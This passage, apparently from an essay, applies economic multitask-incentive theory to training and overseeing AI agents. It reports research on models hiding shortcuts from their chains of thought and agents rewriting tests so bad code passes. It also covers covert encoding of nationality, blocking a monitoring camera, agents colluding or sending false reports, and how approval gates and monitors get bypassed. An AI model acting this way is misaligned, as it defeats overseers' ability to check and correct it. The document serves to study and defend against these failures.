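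In the six-task example, suppose the work runs in the order easy, hard, easy, easy, hard, easy. Splitting the sequence in the middle gives each agent one hard task and two easy ones, and requires one hand-off. Sorting the tasks by measurability requires four hand-offs. At r = 0.1, sorting saves 2.1 before counting hand-offs, so it is worthwhile only if each of the three extra hand-offs costs less than 0.7.

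## Splitting roles across AI models

When a firm gives two tasks to two workers, a bonus for one doesn't change the other's pay or habits. Two copies of a language model, one prompted to write code and the other to review it, are less separate because they have the same parameters. If a developer trains the model on how much working code it writes, the reviewer changes along with the coder.

### What a real split requires

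Task separation protects the unrewarded work of an AI system only under conditions that a firm mostly gets for free.

- The roles have separate parameters, or at least separate training updates. The developer can keep a frozen copy of the model as the reviewer while she trains another copy as the coder.
- The roles have separate rewards. If both earn the same score for each finished feature, training also pushes the reviewer to let code through quickly.
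- Neither role earns more when the other neglects its work. A coder that earns a reward for each approved change does better with a careless reviewer, so training favours whatever makes the reviewer careless, such as long changes with confident summaries.

The condition about neglect is the hardest to meet, because an agent stands to gain from weakness in almost any check. If the developer uses the reviewer's verdict only to decide what to release, and never as a reward, the coder has nothing to gain from fooling the reviewer, but it also learns nothing from the reviewer's objections.

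Holmstrom and Milgrom's proofs about sorting tasks into jobs do not support splitting roles across AI models, because a model needs no compensation for bearing risk. A noisy reward slows training, but the developer can collect more samples to offset this.

The simpler point, that a strong reward cannot erode work done by a model it never trains, may carry over. This helps only if that model does the unmeasured work well without a reward, as a pretrained model that has learned from good examples sometimes will. The developer has an advantage over an employer here because she can copy such a model instead of finding and hiring a second willing worker. But she also has to get the models to work together. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) treats whether the gain from specialists outweighs the extra coordination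 failures as a central question in designing groups of AI agents.

### Generator and grader

Training against a reward model already splits the work in this way. The reward model grades and the developer trains only the generator, so the generator's reward cannot make the grader more lenient. The generator is still rewarded when the grader makes mistakes, which is how models learn to add needless bullet points and disclaimers. If one model does both jobs with the same parameters, the grader is no longer independent. Standard algorithms treat each score as given and do not reward the model for grading generously, but every update may still change how it grades.

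The developer can also protect part of the generator's work by hiding it from the grader. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If a grader also reads it and marks down an answer because the working shows a shortcut, the model may learn to leave shortcuts out of its working. OpenAI therefore aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

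OpenAI discovered that some graders had read its models' chains of thought by mistake, and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the chains of thought of three of its models in 8 percent of episodes.

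OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Access to the working made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a measure of how much a monitor can learn from the working stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed in its review, but pointed out that both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentions dangerous aims in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. That is about 15 episodes in a million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of a multiplication error). Neither measurement would detect this, yet a very long training run might still teach the model not to mention its aims. The review put the chance that training had suppressed anything of this kind at around 3 percent.

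OpenAI found the leak with a system that searches training runs for graders that can read chains of thought. Any developer who relies on a blind grader needs a check like this, because the scores may look normal despite a leak. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and a record of what each grader could read would suit that documentation.

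### Reasoner and writer

Hiding a model's chain of thought from the grader does not fully protect it from the effects of training. Researchers have seen reward training on outputs change the chain of thought too, and Redwood Research thinks this may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The same parameters produce the chain of thought and the answer, so a model that learns to write reassuring answers may also begin to write a reassuring chain of thought.

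The answer also depends on the working that comes before it. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut, and the grader gives 1 to answers that leave it out and 0 to answers that mention it. The answer mentions the shortcut half the time when the working does, and one time in ten when the working doesn't. The average score is then 0.5 when the working mentions the shortcut and 0.9 when it doesn't, so training makes the working mention it less often, even though the grader never reads the working.

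The developer could give the two jobs to different models. A reasoner works on the problem and passes its working to a writer, which produces the answer. She trains the writer on how the answer reads, and the reasoner only on whether the result is correct. The reasoner then gets the same reward for frank working as for silent working if both lead to the same result. She could instead keep one model and apply the reward for style only to the words of the answer. That removes the advantage of silence in the example, but habits learned in the answer can still spread to the working because both use the same parameters.

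Both arrangements give up some useful training, because the developer can no longer use the grader's score to correct muddled reasoning that makes an answer read badly. The split also does not discourage the shortcut, and a reward for correct results may encourage it. Training still gives the writer an incentive to leave out any cheating that the reasoner's working reveals, so anyone looking for cheating has to read that working rather than the answer.

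### Preparing and approving an action

An agent that runs commands or edits files needs a check before it acts. Accountants have long had one person prepare a payment and another approve it, a practice called separation of duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) builds a version with four roles. A planner proposes actions, a gate approves or refuses them, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is fixed code with a file of 17 rules, so no reward can train it to be lenient.

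Jing tested several versions on 313 cases, many of which disguised a forbidden action, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. For comparison, Jing asked three language models to judge a smaller sample of the cases, with instructions to require explicit approval before anything dangerous.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks let through | Harmless tasks that did not run |
|---|---|---|
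| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| Model told to require approval | 89.8–100% | 0–3.3% |

The prompted models would probably do better than the bottom row shows if a person were on hand to answer their requests for approval. Jing counted each request as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. By this count, one of the three models let everything through, but it had asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. The models were also inconsistent, with five runs of the same case agreeing only 49 to 71 percent of the time.

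Splitting the roles accounts for only part of the improvement. The last drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, came from the sandbox, an operating-system limit on where the agent can write. The sandbox restricts the planner instead of reviewing its proposals. It also caused all the failures on harmless tasks, mostly because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked.

The tests also exposed two ways to misuse an approval. In an early version, the agent could get a file approved, change its contents and then run it. Rechecking the exact contents before execution raised the share of tampering blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. The agent could also reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once.

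The sandbox figures come from a simulation. When Jing tried the disguised actions on the real system, 5 of the 66 usable cases (7.6 percent) had an effect. That is close to the simulated rate, but the simulation had predicted different cases. The tests ran on one computer with one operating system and did not cover collusion between agents. They are good evidence for putting a check outside the model, but offer little evidence about using a second model as the check. A second model might detect a danger that no rule describes, but a persuasive request might get past it that would have no effect on fixed code.

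### Combining the outputs of several copies

A developer can also give several copies of a model different instructions for the same task and merge the results. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* analyses when this produces an output that the developer could not get from a single copy. The paper represents an output as a list of amounts, one for each quality. The developer can reward only broader features that mix several qualities, and each copy gives the highest-scoring output it can within its abilities and a fixed budget.

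Suppose she wants a reading list of specialist papers on law and specialist papers on economics, but can score only how well the list covers each subject. A specialist paper adds 1 to its own subject's score, and a general survey adds 0.7 to each. One law paper and one economics paper together score 1 on each subject, while two surveys score 1.4 on each. Under any reward that rises with coverage, a single copy will never include both kinds of specialist paper, because it could earn more by replacing one of each with two surveys. If she asks one copy for law alone and another for economics alone, each supplies specialist papers, and she can join the lists.

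The paper calls this support expansion because the merged output contains qualities that no single copy would have combined. Merging can help in two other ways.

- Feasibility expansion produces an output that is beyond the ability of any one copy. If a copy cannot write a long list without inventing some papers, keeping only the papers that two copies agree on may remove the inventions.
- Binding-set contraction combines outputs that lie at the limits of the model's ability into one that lies inside them. One copy may give as many old papers for each new one as it can, and another as few, and together they make a balanced list.

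A merging method that does none of these things never adds anything, however crude the designer's instructions are. Doing one of them is not always enough, and the paper proves which stricter versions are sufficient. A larger budget cannot replace merging, because it produces more of the same mixture.

In this theory, picking one of the outputs adds nothing, since the copy that produced it could have done so alone. Picking can help in practice because real models vary from one attempt to the next, which the theory leaves out. The theory also deals with what a designer can obtain, but obtaining a good output doesn't help her if she can't recognize it. Combining lists from several copies will not add a quality that all of them neglect.

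### How splits fail

#### Shared blind spots

Comparing lists from two copies of a model removes invented papers only if the copies invent different ones. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of faults will get past both. Copies with the same habits may both miss nearly the same 10 percent, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The developer can measure this by planting known faults and checking what share both reviewers miss. If that share is well above the product of their separate miss rates, the second reviewer adds less than its own miss rate suggests. A newer model may not be much better as a second reviewer, since developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones. Combining a model with fixed rules is more promising, because the two tend to fail on different cases.

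#### Agents that do each other favours

Separate rewards do not stop agents from cooperating against the principal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, A, B and C, shared a processor with 20 cheap hours, although their jobs needed 30. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always for C, and C also used its turn to help A in four trials. In some logs, A described the move as creating an ally.

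When the favour was free, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B could not. A fee of 80 dollars ended the alliance early. A still finished its job, but C completed only the first of its two stages, and some agents less often used up all the cheap hours and left another unable to finish. The researchers had told the agents to maximize their own profit, so the result shows what self-interested agents may do, not that every group of agents is self-interested.

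Agents that approve one another's requests could trade approvals in the same way. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. The developer can check for this by submitting the same request under different agents' names. If the verdict depends on the name, she should stop letting an agent approve requests from any agent whose approval it needs.

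An approver can also fail because the requester controls what it reads. Huang and colleagues had one drone agent send exploration targets and their values to another that could not see the map. They instructed the first agent to put the team's score ahead of its own, but it still often gave false values. An approver should therefore read the action itself instead of the requester's summary, and the developer can check a sample of these summaries against the original records.

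#### Tasks nobody takes

A group can also neglect work that every member knows is necessary. Huang and colleagues gave three agents a project with three steps. Each agent could claim one step, and the project failed if any step was still unclaimed after five rounds. In one version, each step took four units of time, but one paid 5 and the other two paid 1 each. All three runs failed. The agents knew the rule but put off claiming the poorly paid steps, hoping another agent would.

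The prompts again described the agents as reward-seeking, and there were only three runs. But the failure follows the logic of the multitask problem, except that a whole group neglects the poorly rewarded task rather than one worker. It is easy to spot in the log, where the same task stays open round after round while the agents compete for another. The developer can prevent it by assigning the task herself, preferably to an agent whose reward does not depend on which task it does.

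#### No one answerable for the whole

Failures are hardest to notice when every agent does its own job properly. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles kept to them even when their instructions were unclear, and tended not to stop and ask for clarification. They did worst when the instructions were partly clear, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. When the instructions were complete, the agents followed them, and when they were very vague, the agents divided the work themselves.

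In a firm, a customer who gets a bad product can complain to a manager who answers for all the departments. A system of agents may have no such manager, especially if the agents come from different companies. Xian and colleagues point out that the providers' design decisions determine who is accountable and legally liable when such a system fails, and that people often think less about this at first than about performance.

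A developer can test for the gap by taking a few faulty results and asking which role should have caught each fault. If every log looks correct and no role covers the fault, adding another specialist will probably not help. As with a split job in a firm, the developer needs to put one person or agent in charge of the finished work and not reward them for how much gets through.

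## Restricting what the agent may do

Many offices forbid personal phone calls during business hours. A rule that let employees spend 2 percent of their time on such calls might suit everyone better, but someone would have to track the time. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this example to introduce exclusion, the remedy of forbidding an activity. They assume that an employer can ban an activity but cannot limit how much of it an employee does.

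### When to ban an outside activity

In their model, an employee divides his working time between his employer's task and personal business. Each hour on the task is worth p to the employer and earns the employee a commission of α. Spending t hours on a personal activity is worth v(t) to him and nothing to the employer, and each additional hour adds less value than the last.

The employee works until the burden of another hour equals the commission α, so α determines his total hours. Within that total, he spends time on the personal activity until another hour of it is worth only α to him. If the employer allows the activity, all of that time comes out of her task. He gains v(t), she loses pt, and they can share any net gain through the fixed part of his pay. According to Proposition 3, she should therefore allow the activity only if v(t) exceeds pt at the t he would choose, which means his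 average return per hour must be higher than p.

Suppose v(t) = 2√t. Another hour is then worth 1/√t to him, so he stops at t = 1/α². The activity is worth 2/α to him and costs her p/α², so she should allow it exactly when α is more than p/2. If p is 1 and the commission is 0.8, he spends 1.6 hours a week on the activity, which is worth 2.5 to him and costs her 1.6. If the commission is 0.4, he spends 6.25 hours, which is worth 5 to him and costs her 6.25.

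A more valuable activity can be a better candidate for a ban because the employee may spend too long on it. An activity worth 2√t + 0.2t is worth more than the first one for any given amount of time. But at a commission of 0.55, the employee would spend 8.2 hours on it and gain only 7.3, whereas he would spend 3.3 hours on the first activity and gain 3.6.

Proposition 4 gives the best commission as

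α = p / (1 + rσ²/R),

where rσ² again combines the employee's aversion to risk with the noise in the measure, and R is how many more hours he gives the employer's task for each unit increase in the commission. The table applies this to the activity worth 2√t, with p = 1. The employee is happy to work 40 hours a week without a commission, and the burden of another hour rises by 1 with each hour beyond that. The surplus is measured from what a flat wage and a ban would produce.

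| rσ² | Best commission if she allows the activity | Surplus | Best commission if she bans it | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.62 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

As the measure gets noisier, the best commission falls, and eventually the ban becomes worthwhile. When rσ² rises just above 5, the best policy jumps from a commission of 0.64 with no ban to one of about 0.17 with a ban. Once the employer has banned the activity, she no longer needs the commission to keep the employee away from it, so she can lower the rate. A ban can also make a flat wage workable, since without either a ban or a commission this employee would spend the whole week on personal business.

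Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that poorly measured jobs should have more rules, which would explain why a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has less freedom than a salesperson on commission. They suggest that the same reasoning could also explain why electronics firms employed their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure, since a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling competitors' products during working hours. The studies fit this explanation and the earlier one about hard-to-measure customer goodwill equally well, so they don't show which is right.

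### Activities that raise the measure

In this model, an agent with a stronger incentive gets more freedom because personal business competes with the measured task. A salesperson who chats with friends sells less, so a high commission discourages chatting without a rule against it. But some activities raise the measure. A teacher who gives students the answers to a test improves their scores, so a school that increases its bonus for test scores should guard the exam papers more closely.

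The dangerous activities of AI systems are often of this kind. Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests that grade its work. This access helps in some tasks and adds an average of 0.01 per task to the value of its work. It also lets the agent rewrite a test so that bad code passes, which does harm of 1 and scores 1 point more than honest work. Before training, the agent does this once in a million tasks.

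With a KL penalty of weight β, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2, the agent rewrites the tests in about 0.015 percent of tasks, and the access is worth keeping. At β = 0.1, it does so in 2.2 percent, and the expected harm of the access is twice the benefit. At β = 0.05, it rewrites them almost every time. The developer should remove the access once β falls below about 0.11, so in this example the agent should have less freedom when its incentive is stronger.

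Holmstrom and Milgrom's original relation still holds for activities that only waste an agent's time. If a research agent browses irrelevant web pages, a stronger reward for finishing may stop it without the developer having to restrict its web access. To find out which relation applies, she can compare the scores of attempts that used a permission with those that did not, then have reviewers grade some of each. If attempts that used the permission score higher but reviewers find the work no better, she should restrict the permission before strengthening the reward.

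### More tools and less complete evaluation

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation falls further behind as an agent gets more tools. In their model, each tool adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. A fixed share of tool pairs each add another, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluating each quality takes at least some minimum amount of resources, so if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that square, the share of qualities they cover approaches zero.

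Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developer can evaluate five qualities per tool. With ten tools, she can evaluate 50 of the 55 qualities, but with a hundred, she can evaluate only 500 of 5,050.

The assumption that a fixed share of tool pairs interacts is doubtful. Wang and Huang defend it by ruling out the case in which no tools interact, since combining tools would then be pointless. But a calendar and a compiler may never affect each other, and each new tool may interact with only a few existing ones, however many there are. If so, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

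They also reject using one score for the whole task to cover all the interactions, arguing that a single number gives the agent feedback in only one dimension. But their own model describes everything the principal wants with a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded on that number would behave ideally. The difficulty is making the score respond correctly to every quality, and the number of dimensions doesn't show whether it does.

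Wang and Huang's model does not support their further claim that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. If the evaluation covers nothing, the agent gives every quality the same fraction of its proper weight, so it divides its effort perfectly. In the earlier example, a reward model scores clarity but not accuracy, and the reward drives half of the agent's behaviour. That agent achieves 95 percent of the best possible value. If there are 100 equally valuable qualities and the reward still covers only one, it achieves 99.5 percent. For an agent driven only by the reward, the figure falls from 71 to 10 percent. Giving more tools to some agents may therefore be much more dangerous than giving them to others.

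Wang and Huang suggest testing their claim by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the quality of its unevaluated work, but they report no experiments. Even if their conclusion about distortion doesn't hold, the number of pairs is a good reason to limit how many tools an agent has at once. If the developer divides the 100 tools among ten separate tasks, with ten tools each, she has 550 qualities to evaluate instead of 5,050, and her budget again covers most of them.

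### Least privilege

Security engineers use "least privilege" to mean that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs and loses them when the task ends. An agent that summarizes invoices needs to read one folder, but not to send email or change the files.

Unlike the office manager, a developer can use software to cap an agent's total spending at 50 dollars as easily as to forbid spending. The developer therefore often doesn't face Holmstrom and Milgrom's choice between a complete ban and complete freedom. Limits on content remain hard to enforce, because a program that holds an agent to ten emails a day cannot reliably tell whether one of them is misleading.

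Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the example of an AI system that manages workloads in a data centre. The designer can define a safe range of settings and let the system choose freely within it. For an agent that uses a computer, the designer might forbid permanently deleting files. But they warn that there are usually many ways to achieve the same result, so it is hard to define a safe set of actions outside well-understood environments. For example, an agent that cannot delete a file may still be able to overwrite its contents.

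#### Written and enforced limits

Developers should enforce limits outside the model wherever they can, because an agent can break a rule that it has only been told to follow. Jing told language models to require approval before anything dangerous. With nobody there to answer their requests, the models would have let most disguised attacks through, whereas fixed rules and a sandbox blocked most of them.

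A developer can check a limit by attempting the forbidden action herself, from inside the agent's environment and with the agent's credentials. If two agents are supposed to be isolated, she should try to pass a file between them by every route they share, including logs, caches and package servers. She should repeat the check whenever she adds a tool. She should also set an alarm for the agent's failed attempts, because a series of refused connections may be the only warning before one succeeds.

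### Shortening the horizon of training

Permissions work best against actions the developer can foresee. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is meant for multi-step exploits that she cannot foresee or even recognize. It leaves the agent's actions unrestricted but removes the reward for setting up such an exploit.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in situation s that has the highest value of

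r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, honestly or otherwise. MONA replaces this objective with

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. This resembles the ban on personal business, which also works by removing the return from an activity.

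Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and poor code that passed them. Under MONA it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set that it had not seen.
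- **Judging loan applications.** A model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no noticeable effect on its decisions.
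- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the task. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera with a box and push in two.

The loan experiment also showed that a monitor can fail without raising any alarm. One of the models was using nationality in its decisions, but both avoided mentioning it, so the monitor had almost nothing to penalize.

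*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the released data for a neural-network version of the box task. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. After MONA, it exploited the camera in none and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the main grid-world experiments, Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already behaved well, which a developer would not normally have. When they instead based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished each loan application, the hidden signals about nationality came back. Heath tried approval from a small trained classifier. The best version produced no exploits, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this to too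 little training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything also has few chances to exploit the camera, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that approval from a classifier is safe.

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit in a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, so the developer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also show that a short horizon does not strictly rule out longer exploits, because an agent may complete the early steps by accident and then learn to finish the exploit. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such exploits.

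### Limiting capability

A developer might instead limit the agent's overall ability to pursue its objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that manages a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would have caused little trouble, because it could hardly have got a change accepted.

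They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent will do worse than one that knows nothing unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The main proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Real preferences have more structure, so the theorem is a warning about poorly specified rewards and does not give a usable estimate of how much information a real system needs.

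Their other theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a limited agent. It chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀),

where P₀ is spread evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. However little information the reward may contain, some reward and some λ above zero produce a better result than P₀ does. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in their true value.

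The restriction in this theorem is a KL penalty with β = 1/λ, so the theorem does not directly support taking away tools. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a very weak incentive helps a little whenever the reward and true quality have a positive covariance. The theorem proves that a suitable reward and incentive strength exist, but gives no way to find them or to recognize when a real agent has passed the safe point.

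### The cost in useful actions

A restriction prevents whatever good work the agent would have done with the permission. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a ban rules out an activity that would be worth allowing if the employer could measure the main task well. In the worked example, the employer loses 1 a week compared with what she would get if she could measure the employee's work perfectly. For AI agents, Jing's sandbox prevented 11.1 percent of harmless tasks from running.

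An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, that baffled experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. For this reason, and because they thought developers could still catch most exploits by monitoring, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

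The developer can estimate how much legitimate work a permission limit blocks by having reviewers grade a sample of the refused requests. If most were legitimate, she looks for a limit that blocks less, such as one that allows access to one more folder or to one approved website. She should also check what the agent did after each refusal, since it may have found a clumsier route to the same result, or one that is harder to monitor.

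Sometimes the best response is to fix the measure and lift the restriction. If the coding agent is scored with a separate copy of the tests that it cannot access, editing the tests in its own folder no longer raises its score. The developer can then restore the agent's access so that it can do the useful work that requires it.

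## What weak incentives cost in performance

Weakening a reward, like limiting permissions, means losing some useful work. To find out how much, the principal has to separate the drop in the measured score from the loss on her true objective. If a stronger reward would only have produced more test drilling or more confident-sounding answers, the lower score reflects no loss on that objective.

### Output under piece rates, bonuses and flat pay

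In 1994 and 1995, Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. It paid about $20 for each piece of glass they installed and guaranteed about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used monthly records of 3,707 fitters to compare output under the two systems.

Shearer's *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (2004) reports an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Shearer picked nine men at random and assigned them by lot to piece rates or a fixed wage. Each man worked the same number of days under both systems on similar ground, for 120 days of planting in total. The men did not know about the experiment.

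In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers at five Chinese factories a bonus for each item above an hourly target. The bonus came to about 40 percent of base pay. Each worker also spent about a day on ordinary pay, with only a letter of encouragement. Inspectors secretly counted the defects in everything the workers made.

A Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, which researchers had chosen at random from a group of 100. Teachers won prizes worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary if their school did especially well, or improved a lot, on district exams. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) followed the schools during the two-year programme and for one year after it.

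| Workers | Change in the rewarded measure under the stronger incentive | Work the reward did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen fitters | 36% more glass a day; 20% more for the same fitter | Fitters had to redo faulty work unpaid |
| Tree planters | 20% more trees a day | No difference in quality, which the firm checked |
| Factory workers with a flat base wage | 29% more items an hour | Defect rate up 97% |
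| Factory workers with piece-rate base pay | 4% more items an hour | No significant change in defects |
| Teachers | Higher scores on the reward formula | Attendance, homework and dropout rates unchanged |

The researchers read their logarithmic estimates for the fitters and factory workers as percentages, which understates large increases. Converted exactly, the fitters' 36 percent becomes 43 percent and their 20 percent becomes 22 percent. Lazear (2000), the published article, puts the fitters' total gain at 44 percent.

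A firm that pays a flat wage loses less than the drop in output suggests. In Shearer's experiment, tree planters planted 17 percent fewer trees on a fixed wage than on piece rates, and because they earned nearly as much, each tree cost the firm 15 percent more. But planting fewer trees is easier, so planters would accept lower pay. Shearer estimates that if the firm switched to fixed wages permanently and lowered them to reflect this, each tree would cost only 2.7 percent more than under piece rates. This estimate depends on his model of how planters choose their effort, whereas the drop in output comes directly from the experiment.

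An employer may also recover some output without rewarding the measure. In the Chinese factories, workers with a flat base wage produced about 21 percent more than usual on the day they received only the letter, and about 50 percent more than usual with the bonus. The letter worked just as well for those who received it before any bonus, and Hong and colleagues found no rise in defects when they compared each worker's record that day with her earlier one. The effect lasted all day, but it might well fade if such letters became routine.

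These jobs suit piece rates unusually well because a supervisor can count windscreens, trees and packed clocks. Lazear warns that his results do not show that piece rates are good in general, since firms that still pay by the hour presumably have reasons, such as better quality or the expense of measuring output. Helper, Kleiner and Wang note that piece rates have been declining in manufacturing for decades. A gain of around 20 percent for the same worker is therefore a poor estimate of the gain in jobs where output is harder to count.

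### When unmeasured quality suffered

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that agents will neglect only work that earns them nothing. At Safelite, a fitter who broke a windscreen had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass, so careless work reduced his earnings. Under another arrangement, Safelite gave the repair to a random colleague, who wasn't paid for it either, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. The tree-planting firm checked its planters' work under both pay systems. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect much loss of quality at either firm.

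The Chinese factories are a better test. They normally inspected at most 5 percent of the items and did not record who had made them. Defects rose under the bonus, as the theory predicts. The size of the increase is less certain than the 97 percent in the table suggests. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so Hong and colleagues added a small number to every record before taking logarithms. They estimate a 72 percent increase across all the workers, but the plain averages rose only from 1.2 to 1.6 percent of possible defects.

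Other studies that Hong and colleagues cite suggest that a bonus's effect on unrewarded work depends on whether anyone can see that work. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, Hossain and List used tasks whose quality managers could observe and found that a quantity bonus did not lower quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor studied an economics journal that paid its referees to send in reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

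Only the factory workers with a flat base wage clearly traded quality for quantity, a result that also appears in Hong and colleagues' published version (2018). Their model predicts this if each further increase in speed is harder than the last, because workers on piece rates are already near their limit. The result doesn't show that piece rates protect quality, because those workers may have cut corners long before the bonus began, and for them the experiment compares a strong incentive with an even stronger one. The two groups also worked in different factories on different products.

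Some results do not fit the simple theory. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found better work under piece rates than under flat wages. Kim and Slonim found that a generous flat wage made people enter data more accurately but no faster, although in the basic model the size of a fixed payment has no effect on how anyone works. But several studies of existing records give the theory some support, including one by Dumont and colleagues (2008) on Quebec physicians who moved to mixed pay.

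The Kenyan prizes raised the measure without doing much good or much harm. Two thirds of the improvement on the reward formula came from more pupils sitting the exam, because the formula gave absent pupils very low scores. The dropout rate did not change. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but the gains on other exams were small and could have been due to chance. The improvement was larger on multiple-choice questions than on questions where pupils had to supply the answer, which suggests that teachers had taught exam technique.

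Teachers also held more exam-preparation sessions, which in Kenya usually take place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays. They were absent as often as before, about one day in five, and set no more homework, so the extra sessions don't seem to have reduced their ordinary teaching. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, which predicts neglect only if the tasks compete. The gain on the reward formula did not outlast the programme, so a school system that dropped the prizes would score lower on the formula but probably lose very little learning.

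The teachers' accounts would have misled the charity. Three quarters of those interviewed said the programme had led them to set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between schools with and without prizes.

### Who takes the job

Pay affects who works for a firm as well as how hard they work. Under an hourly wage, fast and slow fitters earn the same as long as they meet the minimum standard, so fast fitters can often do better elsewhere. A piece rate gives them a reason to stay. Because Safelite also guaranteed an hourly minimum, slow fitters could stay too, but they no longer earned as much as their faster colleagues.

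When Lazear compared each fitter only with himself, the gain fell from 36 to 20 percent. A little under half of the total therefore came from differences between the people who worked under each system. Lazear attributes much of this to who left and whom the company hired, though some of it could reflect which fitters the company moved to piece rates first. He estimates that the switch raised the monthly odds of leaving by about 44 percent for someone who installed one piece of glass a day, but by only 6 percent for someone who installed 4.4. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 percent, nearly all because of changes in who worked there.

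The experiments with tree planters and factory workers exclude this effect because the same people worked under both systems for a few days. The Kenyan charity deliberately limited it by giving prizes only to teachers who already worked at the schools when the programme began. All three studies may therefore understate how much a permanent flat wage would reduce measured output. They could also miss a benefit, since a flat wage may attract people who enjoy the work that a bonus would lead them to neglect.

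A language model does not apply for jobs or resign, so the selection effect has no obvious equivalent in training. The gain for the same fitter is therefore a better comparison for a trained model than the gain for the company. A developer who trains several models and keeps one is selecting, but she can do that as easily under a weak reward as under a strong one. If she keeps the model with the highest proxy score, she adds to the pressure on the proxy, as best-of-n sampling does.

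### What limits cost in training

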